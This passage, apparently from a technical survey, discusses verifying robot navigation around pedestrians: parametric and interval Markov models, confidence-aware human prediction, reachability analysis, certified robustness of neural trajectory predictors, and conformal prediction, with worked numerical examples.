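Intervals treat the error in each state as separate from the errors in other states. Puggelli and colleagues call this assumption rectangular uncertainty and hoped to relax it in later work to make the analysis less conservative. A softmax model of a walker violates it badly, because one temperature sets the randomness in every state. With intervals, the opponent can still change the temperature from cell to cell, just as it could switch between candidate values for a doubtful table entry.

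Suppose two movements have scores 0.1 apart and the temperature is somewhere between 0.045 and 0.25. The person takes the better movement with a probability $p$ between 0.6 and 0.9. If a crash requires the better movement in one cell and the worse one in the next, its probability is $p(1-p)$, which is between 0.09 and 0.24. Bounding the probabilities separately in each cell gives a wider range, from $0.6\times0.1=0.06$ to $0.9\times0.4=0.36$.

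A parametric Markov model keeps the connection between transition probabilities by writing each one as a function of shared unknowns. If the shared unknown is the temperature, the result of a check is a function of the temperature instead of a single number. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites this ability to express dependencies as the advantage of parametric Markov chains over interval Markov chains.

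Junges and colleagues had no tool for this in 2016 because softmax contains exponentials, and the definitions have changed little. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, still define parametric MDPs with rational functions, meaning fractions of polynomials. A change of variable can remove the exponentials, though. In the running example the summed scores, rounded to two decimals, are 0.54, 0.66 and 0.30. Their differences are multiples of 0.06, so with $z=e^{0.06/\tau}$ the probability of a step to the left is

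$$p_{\text{left}}=\frac{z^4}{z^6+z^4+1}.$$

The same approach works for a whole scene if the modeller rounds all scores to multiples of 0.01, which introduces an error of up to 14% in the odds at a temperature of 0.075. However, the polynomials would be huge, because a single state can require powers in the thirties and the reachability formula combines thousands of states.

With only one unknown, an analyst can do without a formula. The simplest approach is to run an ordinary check at many temperatures, which leaves the values in between uncovered. To cover them, the analyst can cut the temperature range into short pieces, find the lowest and highest probability of each movement within each piece, and solve one interval MDP per piece. With $\beta=1/\tau$ and $\bar x=\sum_j p_jx_j$ for the average score, the slope is

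$$\frac{dp_i}{d\beta}=p_i\,(x_i-\bar x).$$

As the temperature falls, a movement therefore becomes more likely as long as its score is above the average. The step to the left has the middle score, so its probability rises slightly to a peak of 0.35 at a temperature of about 0.5, then falls to 0.08 at 0.05. A movement's highest and lowest probabilities within a piece are easy to find because they always lie at the ends of the piece or at such a peak.

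Parameter lifting, an established technique for rational functions, works similarly. It gives each state its own copy of the parameter, computes bounds, and divides the range further where the bounds are too loose. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) develops finer versions for Markov chains. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) extends parametric checks to a class of models without fixed time steps. The method converts such a model into a parametric MDP with arbitrarily small error, but the conversion is the main bottleneck.

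### Sampling the unknowns

Splitting the parameter ranges into pieces takes too long when there are more than a few unknown parameters. Chi and colleagues instead draw random parameter values, check the MDP for each with its own optimal strategy, and fit one polynomial to all the results. The method also returns an error margin, which holds with a chosen confidence for all but a chosen fraction of the parameter values. It doesn't require softmax to be a rational function, because each sample is an ordinary MDP. But the guarantee doesn't identify the excepted values, which could be the dangerous ones.

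Sampling is better for handling differences between people than for finding a worst case. The approach in Badings's (2025) doctoral thesis on uncertain stochastic systems assumes that the parameters follow a distribution but requires only samples from it. Suppose an engineer builds a separate model for each of the 25 people in the virtual room, and the robot meets its requirement with every one of them. If those people are a random sample and their fitted values are accurate, then, with 95% confidence, the robot would violate the requirement with at most 11% of the population.

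The sensitivity test that Junges and colleagues wanted for every Q-table entry involves far too many unknowns for symbolic tools, which rarely cope with more than dozens of parameters according to Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*. Their alternative estimates the slopes from simulated runs and accepts any suitably smooth transition function, including softmax. If $C$ is 1 for runs that end in a crash and 0 for all others, the slope of the crash probability with respect to a parameter $\theta$ is

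$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\Pr(\text{crash})=\mathbb{E}\Big[C\sum_t\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p_t\Big],$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the movement that occurred at step $t$. For $\theta=\beta$, each term in the sum is the score of that movement minus the average score at that point. One set of runs yields the slopes for all table entries, and the computer never has to store the full model.

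The method has limits for safety work. Only runs that end in a crash contribute to the estimate, so if one run in a thousand crashes, the estimate needs a very large number of runs. A slope describes small changes around the current values and isn't a bound. The method also requires a Markov chain, so the analyst must first fix the robot's strategy and break all ties. Still, it can show which entries deserve more data. Badings likewise uses slopes in parametric models to learn more from each new sample.

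### When ranges make the robot too cautious

A robot that uses robust planning to allow for every error at once may hardly move. Puggelli and colleagues cite a similar example from finance. Under an interval model, the safest portfolio puts all the money into the asset with the least bad worst case. An ellipsoidal model rules out the possibility that all the assets reach their worst cases together, so the safest portfolio spreads the money over several of them.

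Whether a robust check is too cautious depends on where the errors in the learned probabilities come from. Suppose a robot on a pavement spends ten steps beside a person, each with a computed crash risk of 0.7% and an upper bound of 1.1%. Over all ten steps, the computed risk is about 7% and the robust one about 11%. If the errors in different states are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the true risk will probably be much closer to 7%. If the errors all come from one wrong temperature or table entry, 11% may be realistic.

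Recent work mostly makes robust models more expressive and does less to narrow the ranges. In He and Parker's uncertain simultaneous games, players can have separate goals as well as directly opposed ones. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses richer properties than reachability, and *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) looks for permissive strategies, which allow the robot several actions in a state. A planner could then choose the quicker of two acceptable moves.

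An engineer can also apply the ranges to safety alone. The planner would discard every strategy whose worst-case crash probability exceeds the limit, then pick the remaining strategy that is fastest under the fitted probabilities. An overestimate of the time lost to a cautious pedestrian then does not affect the route. If no strategy remains, the ranges may be too wide for the chosen limit, and the engineer can use slopes such as those of Gall and colleagues to help choose which situations to record next.

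## Checking models that update during use and neural network predictors

A temperature range wide enough for everyone a robot might meet makes the robot cautious around all of them. A robot that watches one person can narrow the range, because each observed step is evidence about how well the model describes that person. But the model used for forecasting then keeps changing, and a check made before the robot sets off covers only the initial model.

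### A belief about the temperature

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced confidence-aware prediction. The robot estimates the inverse temperature $\beta$ of a softmax model of how a person walks, and the paper treats $\beta$ as a measure of how far the robot should trust that model, not of how rational the person is. Somebody who walks around a coffee spill that is missing from the robot's map is behaving sensibly, but the model fits them badly.

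In their example, a step's score is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with that step. If the goal is five metres ahead, a one-metre sidestep lengthens the route by about 1.1 metres. The sidestep is then about 60,000 times less likely than a step straight ahead at $\beta=10$, but only 5% less likely at $\beta=0.05$.

The robot assigns a probability $b(\beta)$ to each of about ten values of $\beta$. After it sees the person take action $u$ in state $x$, it applies Bayes' rule:

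$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)=\frac{P(u\mid x;\beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u\mid x;\beta')\,b(\beta')}.$$

The running example shows the effect with just two candidate temperatures, 0.075 and 0.5. Suppose the right-hand obstacle counts, the robot starts with a 90% belief in the lower temperature, and the person then steps right. That step has a probability of 0.0067 at the lower temperature and 0.214 at the higher one, so the new belief in the lower temperature is

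$$\frac{0.0067\times0.9}{0.0067\times0.9+0.214\times0.1}\approx0.22.$$

If the person faced the same choice again, the forecast would be much wider.

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the step | 0.182 | 0.791 | 0.027 |
| Forecast after the step | 0.306 | 0.526 | 0.168 |

Confidence falls faster than it recovers. The step to the right divides the odds in favour of the lower temperature by 32, but a step straight ahead multiplies them by only 1.9. The person would have to take six steps straight ahead in the same situation to restore the original belief. Fisac and colleagues also move the belief slightly towards equal probabilities between observations, so older steps gradually lose influence.

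They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter, comparing a robot that updated $\beta$ with robots that kept it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots did about equally well. When people avoided a spill that the robot didn't know about, the updating robot generally stayed farther away from them than the others did and still arrived sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, all three robots kept similar distances, but the updating robot was several seconds faster. The method assumes that people don't react to the robot, which can't be tested with replayed walks.

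The planner rejects any position where the predicted collision probability exceeds 1%, after allowing for the largest possible error in the robot's own flight path. It estimates the risk of a whole path as the highest collision probability at any single moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic because the risk of the whole path can be much higher, as it can with a shield that limits only the risk of each step. They argue that the robot can abandon a plan when the risk rises, but the estimate is still not an upper bound on the path's risk.

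### Faster forecasts

Updating the belief takes little computation, and most of the computing time goes into projecting it forward over all the places the person might go. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* replaces this projection with 8,192 simulated walkers on a graphics processor. Each walker draws a value of $\beta$ and a destination from the robot's current belief, keeps both for the whole forecast, and moves at random according to the softmax probabilities.

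With five values of $\beta$ and ten destinations, a ten-step forecast took 0.008 seconds on a graphics processor and 2.493 seconds in plain Python on an ordinary processor. The paper reports this as a 300-fold speed-up, but compiled code on the ordinary processor took 0.229 seconds, so the graphics processor itself contributes a factor of about 29.

In a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, the system produced forecasts for five people 11 times per second, using 21 possible destinations. With two people and eight destinations, it produced 45 forecasts per second while the robot drove at up to 1.1 metres per second.

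At first the robot was too cautious among several people because the forecasts covered most of the free floor. The researchers therefore changed the model so that a person standing still had almost no chance of setting off quickly. This freed up space but removed from the forecast a movement that real people sometimes make. The planner also penalises a position only if its collision probability is at least 10%, ten times the limit used by Fisac and colleagues. The robot had some near misses, which the paper attributes to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. People often changed course in response to the robot, and the model doesn't include this reaction.

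### Every position a person can reach

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes every state that a system can reach at a given time under some sequence of allowed inputs, so it does not rely on exact probabilities. The state can vary continuously, so there is no need to divide the floor into cells beforehand, although the numerical solution still uses a grid.

Suppose the system changes according to $\dot z=f(z,u)$, where $z$ is the state and $u$ an input from the allowed set $\mathcal U$. Choose a function $l(z)$ that is zero or negative exactly on the set of starting states. The method then solves the differential equation

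$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u\in\mathcal U}\nabla V\cdot f(z,u)=0,\qquad V(0,z)=l(z),$$

and the states reachable at time $t$ are those with $V(t,z)\le0$.

For a person who starts within 0.3 metres of the origin and can walk in any direction at up to 1 metre per second, $l(z)=\lVert z\rVert-0.3$ and the solution is $V(t,z)=\lVert z\rVert-0.3-t$. The reachable set is a disc whose radius grows by a metre every second. After four seconds it covers 58 square metres, which is more than the floor area in the experiment with five people, so a robot that had to avoid the entire disc could hardly move.

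Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, shrink the set by allowing only actions that are likely enough under the robot's current belief. The state $z$ contains both the person's position and that belief, and the allowed set is

$$\mathcal U(z)=\{u:\ P(u\mid z)\ge\delta\}.$$

As the person moves, the belief changes and so do the allowed actions. In an MDP, the equivalent would be to delete every transition with probability below $\delta$, treat the rest as nondeterministic and check which states are still reachable.

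The threshold method helps when the model is wrong. In one example, the robot's model contained two possible goals, but the person walked to a third point midway between them. An ordinary Bayesian forecast gave too little probability to the route straight ahead, and the simulated robot collided with the person. With the threshold method, walking straight ahead counted as likely enough, so the robot kept clear. A test with a small wheeled robot and a real person was also safe.

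Bansal and colleagues give a condition under which the set is reliable: every action that is likely enough under the person's true behaviour must also be likely enough under the robot's belief. The set then contains every position the person can reach through those actions. The robot's probabilities can be wrong as long as they correctly separate likely actions from unlikely ones.

But people sometimes do unlikely things. With $\delta=0.05$ and a temperature of 0.075, the set for the running example would exclude the step to the right, which has a probability of 0.0067. If the same probability were excluded at every step, 18% of 30-step walks would include at least one excluded movement. The method doesn't calculate this figure, because it produces a set of positions without probabilities. Raising $\delta$ gives the robot more room but excludes more real behaviour.

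### How quickly the robot can learn

In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021), Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same mathematics to analyse the learning rule itself. They treat the robot's estimate as part of the state and the person's actions as the input that changes it, then compute which estimates the robot could reach and how long that could take. The most informative actions give the shortest time, and the least informative give the longest.

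The longest time the robot can take to learn depends heavily on which actions the analyst allows. Suppose the robot in the running example starts with a 10% belief in the lower temperature and needs 90%. The odds have to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Each step straight ahead multiplies them by 1.88, so seven such steps are enough if the situation repeats. A step to the left multiplies them by 0.47. If the analysis allows every action with a probability of at least 0.1 at the lower temperature, the person can keep stepping left and the robot's belief never reaches 90%. If the limit is 0.2, only steps straight ahead remain, and the belief reaches 90% within seven steps.

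In an earlier example by Bansal and colleagues, a robot started with a 10% belief that a person was walking purposefully rather than at random. That belief took between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to reach 90%, depending on how directly the person walked.

One use for these times is contingency planning. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated an automated car turning left while an oncoming driver might go straight or turn. The car first follows a path that is safe in both cases, then commits to one of two plans at a chosen branching time. If it commits before it has learned what the driver is doing, it may no longer have a safe option. The table compares a branching time of 0.33 seconds, chosen by rule of thumb, with the computed worst-case learning time. A negative gap means the cars overlapped.

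| Planner | Initial belief about the driver | Average distance left to the goal | Average smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both cases throughout | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branches at the worst-case learning time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
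| Branches at the worst-case learning time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Branches at the worst-case learning time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

Branching at the computed time gave better progress than guarding against both cases, with only slightly smaller gaps. However, the standard deviations of the gaps are larger than the averages, and Bajcsy and colleagues don't report the number of collisions, so the averages alone don't show that every run was safe.

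They also analysed the confidence-aware method. In a simulated bookshop, they computed the shortest time in which a robot could become 90% sure that its model didn't fit the person. With even starting odds, this time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, depending on where the person stood. It was shorter in open space, where a person could reveal a different goal by walking away from the expected one, than in a cramped corner, where every available movement was compatible with several goals.

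These are best-case times, so a real robot may rely on a wrong model for longer. A person moving at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.8 metres in 2.72 seconds. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore recommend more caution in confined areas, where the robot needs more time to notice its mistake. An optimistic initial belief also lengthens the delay.

The starting estimate matters for other learning rules too. In another test, the robot used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate to better explain the latest observation. It estimated how much a person cared about avoiding obstacles, on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting from 0.9, it needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that the true value was 0.1, whereas from 0.25 it could reach any other value in under 2.2 seconds.

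This analysis is practical only for very small models. Each additional possibility the robot considers adds a dimension to the state, and the grid used to solve the equation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The 2026 system with 21 destinations and five values of $\beta$ has 105 combinations, so its belief alone has 104 dimensions. Bajcsy and colleagues hope approximate methods will extend the approach.

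### What robustness means for a neural predictor

Neural networks that forecast walking paths are harder still to analyse. A typical one receives the positions of a person and their neighbours over the past 3.2 seconds and returns several possible paths for the next 4.8 seconds. It has no short list of scores from which to build an MDP. Researchers usually check the narrower property that small changes to the observed positions don't move the forecast too far.

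Such changes can come from tracking errors or from an adversary who moves in a way designed to mislead the network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TrajPAC*, give two formal versions of the property. Let $X$ be the observed positions, $r$ the largest allowed change to each coordinate and $s$ the largest acceptable error. The distance $D$ between two paths is the average distance between their corresponding positions. Then:

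- *Label robustness* requires every forecast for every path within $r$ of $X$ to stay within $s$ of the path the person really took.
- *Pure robustness* requires every such forecast to stay within $s$ of some forecast for the undisturbed $X$.

Pure robustness covers only stability, while label robustness also covers accuracy, so it can be checked only on recordings, where the person's later path is known.

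TrajPAC approximates the network with a simpler function. It draws many disturbed copies of the observed path, runs the network on each, and measures the distance $D$. It then fits a linear function of the coordinates to these distances, with the smallest margin $\lambda$ that covers every sample. The highest value of a linear function over a box is easy to compute. If that value plus $\lambda$ is below $s$, TrajPAC reports that the forecast is robust. If not, it searches for a real counterexample and reports "unknown" when it finds none.

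The number of samples determines the strength of the guarantee. With $T_p$ observed positions per person and $N$ neighbours, TrajPAC needs

$$K\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\eta+2T_p(N+1)+1\Big)$$

samples for the linear function and its margin to hold for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of random disturbances, with confidence $1-\eta$. Zhang, Xu and colleagues set both $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ to 0.01. With eight observed positions and five neighbours, the formula requires about 20,300 samples.

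The researchers tested TrajPAC on four networks and 15 recorded walks, with $r=0.03$ metres and a limit of 1 metre for label robustness and 0.5 metres for pure robustness. Standard attacks on two of the networks found no counterexample in any case that TrajPAC had reported as robust. Fitting the linear function took about a second, but running the networks took much longer. Trajectron++ produced about 52 samples per second, so 20,300 samples would take six and a half minutes. MID was slower, taking about 20 hours to produce 10,000 samples, and the researchers used fewer for it.

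The experiments also checked a weaker property than the definitions describe. They measured the distance to the best of 20 forecasts, so a network could pass even if the other 19 were far off, and a robot doesn't know in advance which one is best.

### Adding noise to obtain a certificate

Unlike TrajPAC, which leaves the network as it is, randomised smoothing builds a new predictor around it. The new predictor runs the network on many copies of the observed path, each with random noise added, and combines the forecasts so that a single misleading input has less influence. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) combine the forecasts by taking the median of each predicted coordinate.

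Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $R$ the largest total change to the observed path and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When the path changes by at most $R$, this median stays between the $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(R/\sigma)$ quantiles of the noisy forecasts for the original path. With $R=0.1$ metres and $\sigma=0.2$ metres, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.4 metres narrows the range to the 40th and 60th percentiles but usually makes the forecast less accurate.

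Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly when a filter removed some of the noise before the input reached the network. It raised the average error of the network EqMotion at the end of its forecast from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. However, the farthest point within the certified bounds was on average 2.07 metres from the person's true final position. The predicted path touched a neighbour in 10.6% of cases, while the certified region contained one in 57%. A robot that treated the whole region as occupied would therefore often be blocked, although the higher figure doesn't mean that a collision was likely.

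Bahari and colleagues criticise TrajPAC for giving only a probabilistic guarantee and for often needing more than 30,000 samples. Their method uses 100 samples and takes less than 0.1 seconds per forecast. But their theorem applies to exact quantiles, and 100 samples give only estimates. At 95% confidence, an estimate of the 69th percentile could correspond to anything from about the 60th to the 78th, so their guarantee is also partly statistical. In the main experiments, the guarantee covers changes to only one person's path. Adding noise to everyone in the scene increased the average size of the bounds from 0.99 to 1.21 metres.

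Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, extend smoothing to all of a network's forecasts instead of only the best one. They count how often the forecasts for a noisy path stay within $s$ of the path the person really took. If $p$ is a lower confidence bound on that probability and exceeds one half, the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With 1,000 noisy paths and the study's confidence level, even a perfect record supports a $p$ of only about 0.992. This limits the radius to at most 0.73 metres when $\sigma=0.3$ metres. The table gives the radii for one recorded walk near a hotel.

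| Network | Error limit 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | None | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
| MemoNet | None | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

A radius of 0.73 metres is much larger than the disturbances in the other two studies, but an average error limit of 2 metres is too generous for deciding whether a robot can pass somebody on a pavement. The certificate guarantees that, after any change up to $R$, at least half of the noisy copies would still give acceptable forecasts, but it doesn't directly bound the single path that the method returns. A robot also can't calculate the certificate while driving, because the calculation uses the person's true later path.

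Smoothing can also help without a certificate, though not reliably. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested it on forecasts of vehicles at roundabouts. An attack that shifted the observed path by at most 0.25 metres raised the average error of Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. When they trained the network with noise in the vehicle's steering and acceleration and also smoothed its forecasts, the error under attack fell to 0.49 metres, but the error without an attack rose to 0.38 metres. Applying strong noise of the same kind without retraining raised the error under attack to 10.6 metres. Another network, ADAPT, was barely vulnerable to attack even without smoothing, and adding noise to its position data nearly tripled its error without an attack.

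### Stable but wrong

The checks differ in the inputs they cover and in what they establish about them.

| Method | Inputs covered | What the check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reachability (Bansal and colleagues) | Every sequence of sufficiently likely human actions | The person stays within the computed set, if the belief separates likely from unlikely actions correctly |
| Learning-time analysis (Bajcsy and colleagues) | Every allowed sequence of human actions | The shortest and longest time before the robot's estimate reaches a given value |
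| TrajPAC | All but about 1% of random changes up to 3 cm per coordinate | The measured forecast error stays below a limit |
| Median smoothing (Bahari and colleagues) | Every change to the path up to 10 cm in total | The smoothed forecast stays within computed bounds |
| TrajRS | Every change up to the certified radius | At least half of the noisy copies give forecasts close to the person's true path |

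A network that always predicts that everybody will stand still is perfectly stable but nearly useless. Bahari and colleagues note that smoothing approaches this extreme as the noise grows, because the predictor then returns the same answer for every input and its bounds become as tight as possible. Less extreme cases occur in practice. On two of the three walks that Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested in a scene called Univ, the network MemoNet was purely robust, meaning that small disturbances barely moved its forecasts. It was not label-robust, because even the best of its 20 forecasts could be more than a metre from the person's true path on average.

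Requiring stability can also penalise a predictor for responding to real changes. For example, a predictor might simply repeat the person's last observed step. If the last two positions are off by 3 centimetres per coordinate in opposite directions, its forecast shifts by an average of 0.59 metres over 12 steps and fails the 0.5-metre test. But at a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the same change could equally be a real turn of about nine degrees. A predictor that doesn't respond to it will be less sensitive to tracking errors but slower to predict the turn. Confidence-aware prediction conflicts with the stability requirement because its forecast is supposed to change quickly after a surprising step.

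None of the checks on neural predictors includes the robot's own moves or computes the chance of a collision over a crossing. Bahari and colleagues distinguish their bounds from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building regions that contain the person's true position with a chosen frequency. Their bounds limit where the forecast can go when its input changes, but the person may still walk outside them.

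## What a result about the model says about real people

Suppose a checker finds that a robot's plan gives it a 99% chance of crossing a walkway without a collision. That figure applies to real crossings only if all of the following are true:

1. The program translated the learned model, the robot and the scene correctly.
2. The learned probabilities match how often people make each movement.
3. The scene resembles those in which the researchers recorded people.
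4. The person resembles the people they recorded.
5. The robot doesn't change how the person walks, or the model includes the change.

A model checker takes all five for granted, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

### Encoding, scene and person

The translation is the easiest part to test because the test needs no people. An engineer can run the original walking simulation thousands of times and compare how often an event occurs with the probability the checker computes. This should expose the dead ends at the edge of the grid, for instance, where the original walker would carry on. The exact cell size seems to matter little for predicting steps, since Zhang and colleagues found their model fairly robust as long as the cells were between 0.3 and 0.9 metres wide.

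Zhang and colleagues' fitted values also worked in new layouts, but these all used the same kinds of object in the same virtual room. They expect the value of avoiding an obstacle to stay stable when the number of obstacles or the look of the surroundings changes moderately. They also suggest that a rise in prediction error could reveal other influences. Their experiment didn't test this. *When Environments Shift* (2026), on planning under changed conditions, lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the possible causes of a mismatch with the training data.

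The match between the subjects and other people is more doubtful. Even the undergraduates in the study differed clearly from one another. In the accuracy test, the model also predicted each person's walk from that person's other walks, but a robot on a pavement has usually never seen the person before.

How close people come to a robot can depend on their age and experience. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) cites an experiment in which many adults meeting a robot for the first time stopped 0.45 to 1.2 metres away, while children stopped 1.2 to 3.6 metres away. In a follow-up, people who had met the robot before came closer. A model fitted during a robot's first weeks in a neighbourhood could therefore go out of date as residents get used to the robot.

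Trials with robots often have narrow samples too. The ten participants in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) were all men, with an average age of 22.9, and were told to react to the robot as if it were a bicycle on a sidewalk. Of the 32 volunteers in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), 20 were already familiar with mobile robots and, according to the paper, were likely to be biased in the robot's favour.

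### How people walk near robots

Wojcikiewicz and colleagues measured the reactions of pedestrians who had been given no instructions, using four sets of recordings from public spaces in Europe, North America and Asia. The two largest, SCAND and CrowdBot, provided about 26,000 moving pedestrians. The table shows how much more room people left around a robot than around another pedestrian when passing close by.

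| Recordings | Low crowding | Medium crowding | High crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAND, robots mostly at about 1.5 m/s | 0.23 m | 0.13 m | 0.05 m |
| CrowdBot, robot at up to 1.3 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.06 m | 0.08 m |

In a third set, where the robot mostly stood still, the difference was small and inconsistent. People turned, accelerated and slowed down in almost the same way near robots as near other people. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues infer that people adjust their path slightly and early. For example, a person who turns by 2.6 degrees five metres before reaching the robot ends up 0.23 metres farther to the side.

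The walking model of Junges and colleagues, with its 45-degree turns, can't represent such a small adjustment, so the modeller has to choose between a person who ignores the robot and one who avoids it by whole cells. The measurements support the first choice as a cautious approximation to typical behaviour, but they don't show how often somebody steps in front of a robot without looking.

The robot's speed may also affect how close people come to it. In the CrowdBot recordings, the closest distance grew by about 0.4 metres for every additional metre per second of robot speed, and by half as much in dense crowds. Scores learned from stationary obstacles don't include this effect. But Wojcikiewicz and colleagues caution that their recordings don't establish causes, and a robot that slows down whenever people come close would produce the same pattern.

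Laboratory measurements make it unclear what should count as safe. In *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction*, a 2025 study, participants avoided a mobile robot in every trial, but their minimum distance from it averaged 0.66 metres. Lo and colleagues would count that distance as a collision if the robot were moving faster than 0.3 metres per second.

People also change their behaviour as they learn what a robot does. *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026) varied how much consideration a robot showed to people walking near it. People curved farthest away from the least considerate robot, and the estimated probability that they avoided it more as the trial went on was 96%, compared with 37% for the most considerate of the three settings. A walking model without memory can't reproduce this change over time.

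### Comparing computed and recorded walks

A checker can compute quantities that researchers can also count in recordings, such as the number of obstacles hit and the number of steps to the goal. To test the model on someone new, an engineer could fit it to 24 of the 25 people in the virtual room, build the behaviour MDP for a layout that the remaining person walked through, and compare the computed quantities with that person's recording. The engineer could then repeat this for each of the others.

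Suppose the model gives each person a 90% chance of reaching the goal within 30 steps. With one walk per person, about 22 or 23 of the 25 should succeed. If only 17 do, the model is almost certainly wrong, because it gives a count that low a probability of 0.2%. When ties produce a range instead of a single value, the recorded average should lie between the computed minimum and maximum, allowing for sampling error. If it falls outside by more than that, the model doesn't fit, however the ties are resolved.

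Arrival times and object counts don't directly test the small softmax probabilities. To test them, the engineer can collect all the situations in which the model gives some movement a probability of about 0.7%. If the model is right, people should make the movement about 14 times in 2,000 such situations. If they make it 40 times, the computed risk from that movement is too low by a factor of almost three. The model could well fail this test, given how poorly plain softmax did in the comparison by Al-Haideri and Farooq.

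A planner can exploit the model's errors, so its strategy may lead to situations that are rare in earlier recordings. For the last test, the engineer therefore needs new recordings of people meeting a robot that is following the strategy, perhaps first in virtual reality, where a collision is harmless.

### Average error and rare failures

Most forecasting studies report an average error, which is a poor guide to collision risk. Suppose one forecaster is always wrong by 0.2 metres, while another is wrong by 0.1 metres in 99% of cases and by 3 metres in the rest. The second has a lower average error, about 0.13 metres. A robot that keeps a margin of 0.5 metres around each forecast position is safe with the first forecaster, but with the second the person is outside the margin in 1% of forecasts.

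The average error limits how often large errors can occur, but the limit is very weak. If errors average 0.13 metres, errors of 0.5 metres or more can make up at most $0.13/0.5=26\%$ of cases. No tighter limit follows from the average alone.

Large errors also tend to cluster in difficult situations. In *SPARC*, Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) built a model that forecasts body movements and estimates how unfamiliar each input is. For the 10% of inputs with the highest estimates, the error was 1.79 times the overall average. If people move in unfamiliar ways when a robot startles them, a low average error from ordinary walking is especially misleading.

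### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the average with a region that contains the person's next position with a chosen frequency. It works with any forecaster and requires no assumption about the shape of the errors. The engineer first measures the forecaster's errors on $n$ new recordings and sorts them from smallest to largest, $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$. For an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the region around each later forecast has the radius

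$$s_{(q)},\qquad q=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the short proof in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. It assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it is at most $s_{(q)}$ with probability $q/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 recorded errors and a 5% miss rate, the radius is the 95th smallest error. A miss rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 recorded errors.

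The guarantee holds on average over all situations, so a region with 95% coverage could contain the person 98% of the time in the easiest nine tenths of situations and only 68% of the time in the hardest tenth. Hossain and colleagues, whose forecaster uses 95% regions of this kind, note that strong guarantees for particular situations remain difficult.

Conformal prediction therefore complements model checking. It doesn't depend on softmax or learned rewards, but a region for one forecast doesn't give the probability of a crash over a whole crossing. An engineer could combine the two methods by letting the second player in the game put the person anywhere inside the region. If the robot's strategy avoids a collision wherever the second player puts the person over 30 steps, the crash probability is at most $30\alpha$. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 1% would take at least 2,999 recorded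 forecast errors, all from people near a robot already using that strategy.

### A robot arm that watches its operator

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction for a person working near a robot arm. Two cameras record the person, and a neural network estimates the positions of 13 joints. A second network uses two seconds of movement to forecast the next 0.4 seconds. The system puts a sphere around each forecast joint position and uses the spheres to build the space the body could occupy. The arm executes a movement only if it can stop without entering that space.

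The spheres were calibrated to contain each joint 99.99% of the time. On the test recordings, the miss rate was 0.016%, slightly above the intended 0.01%. In 1.3% of forecasts, at least one joint was outside its sphere at some point.

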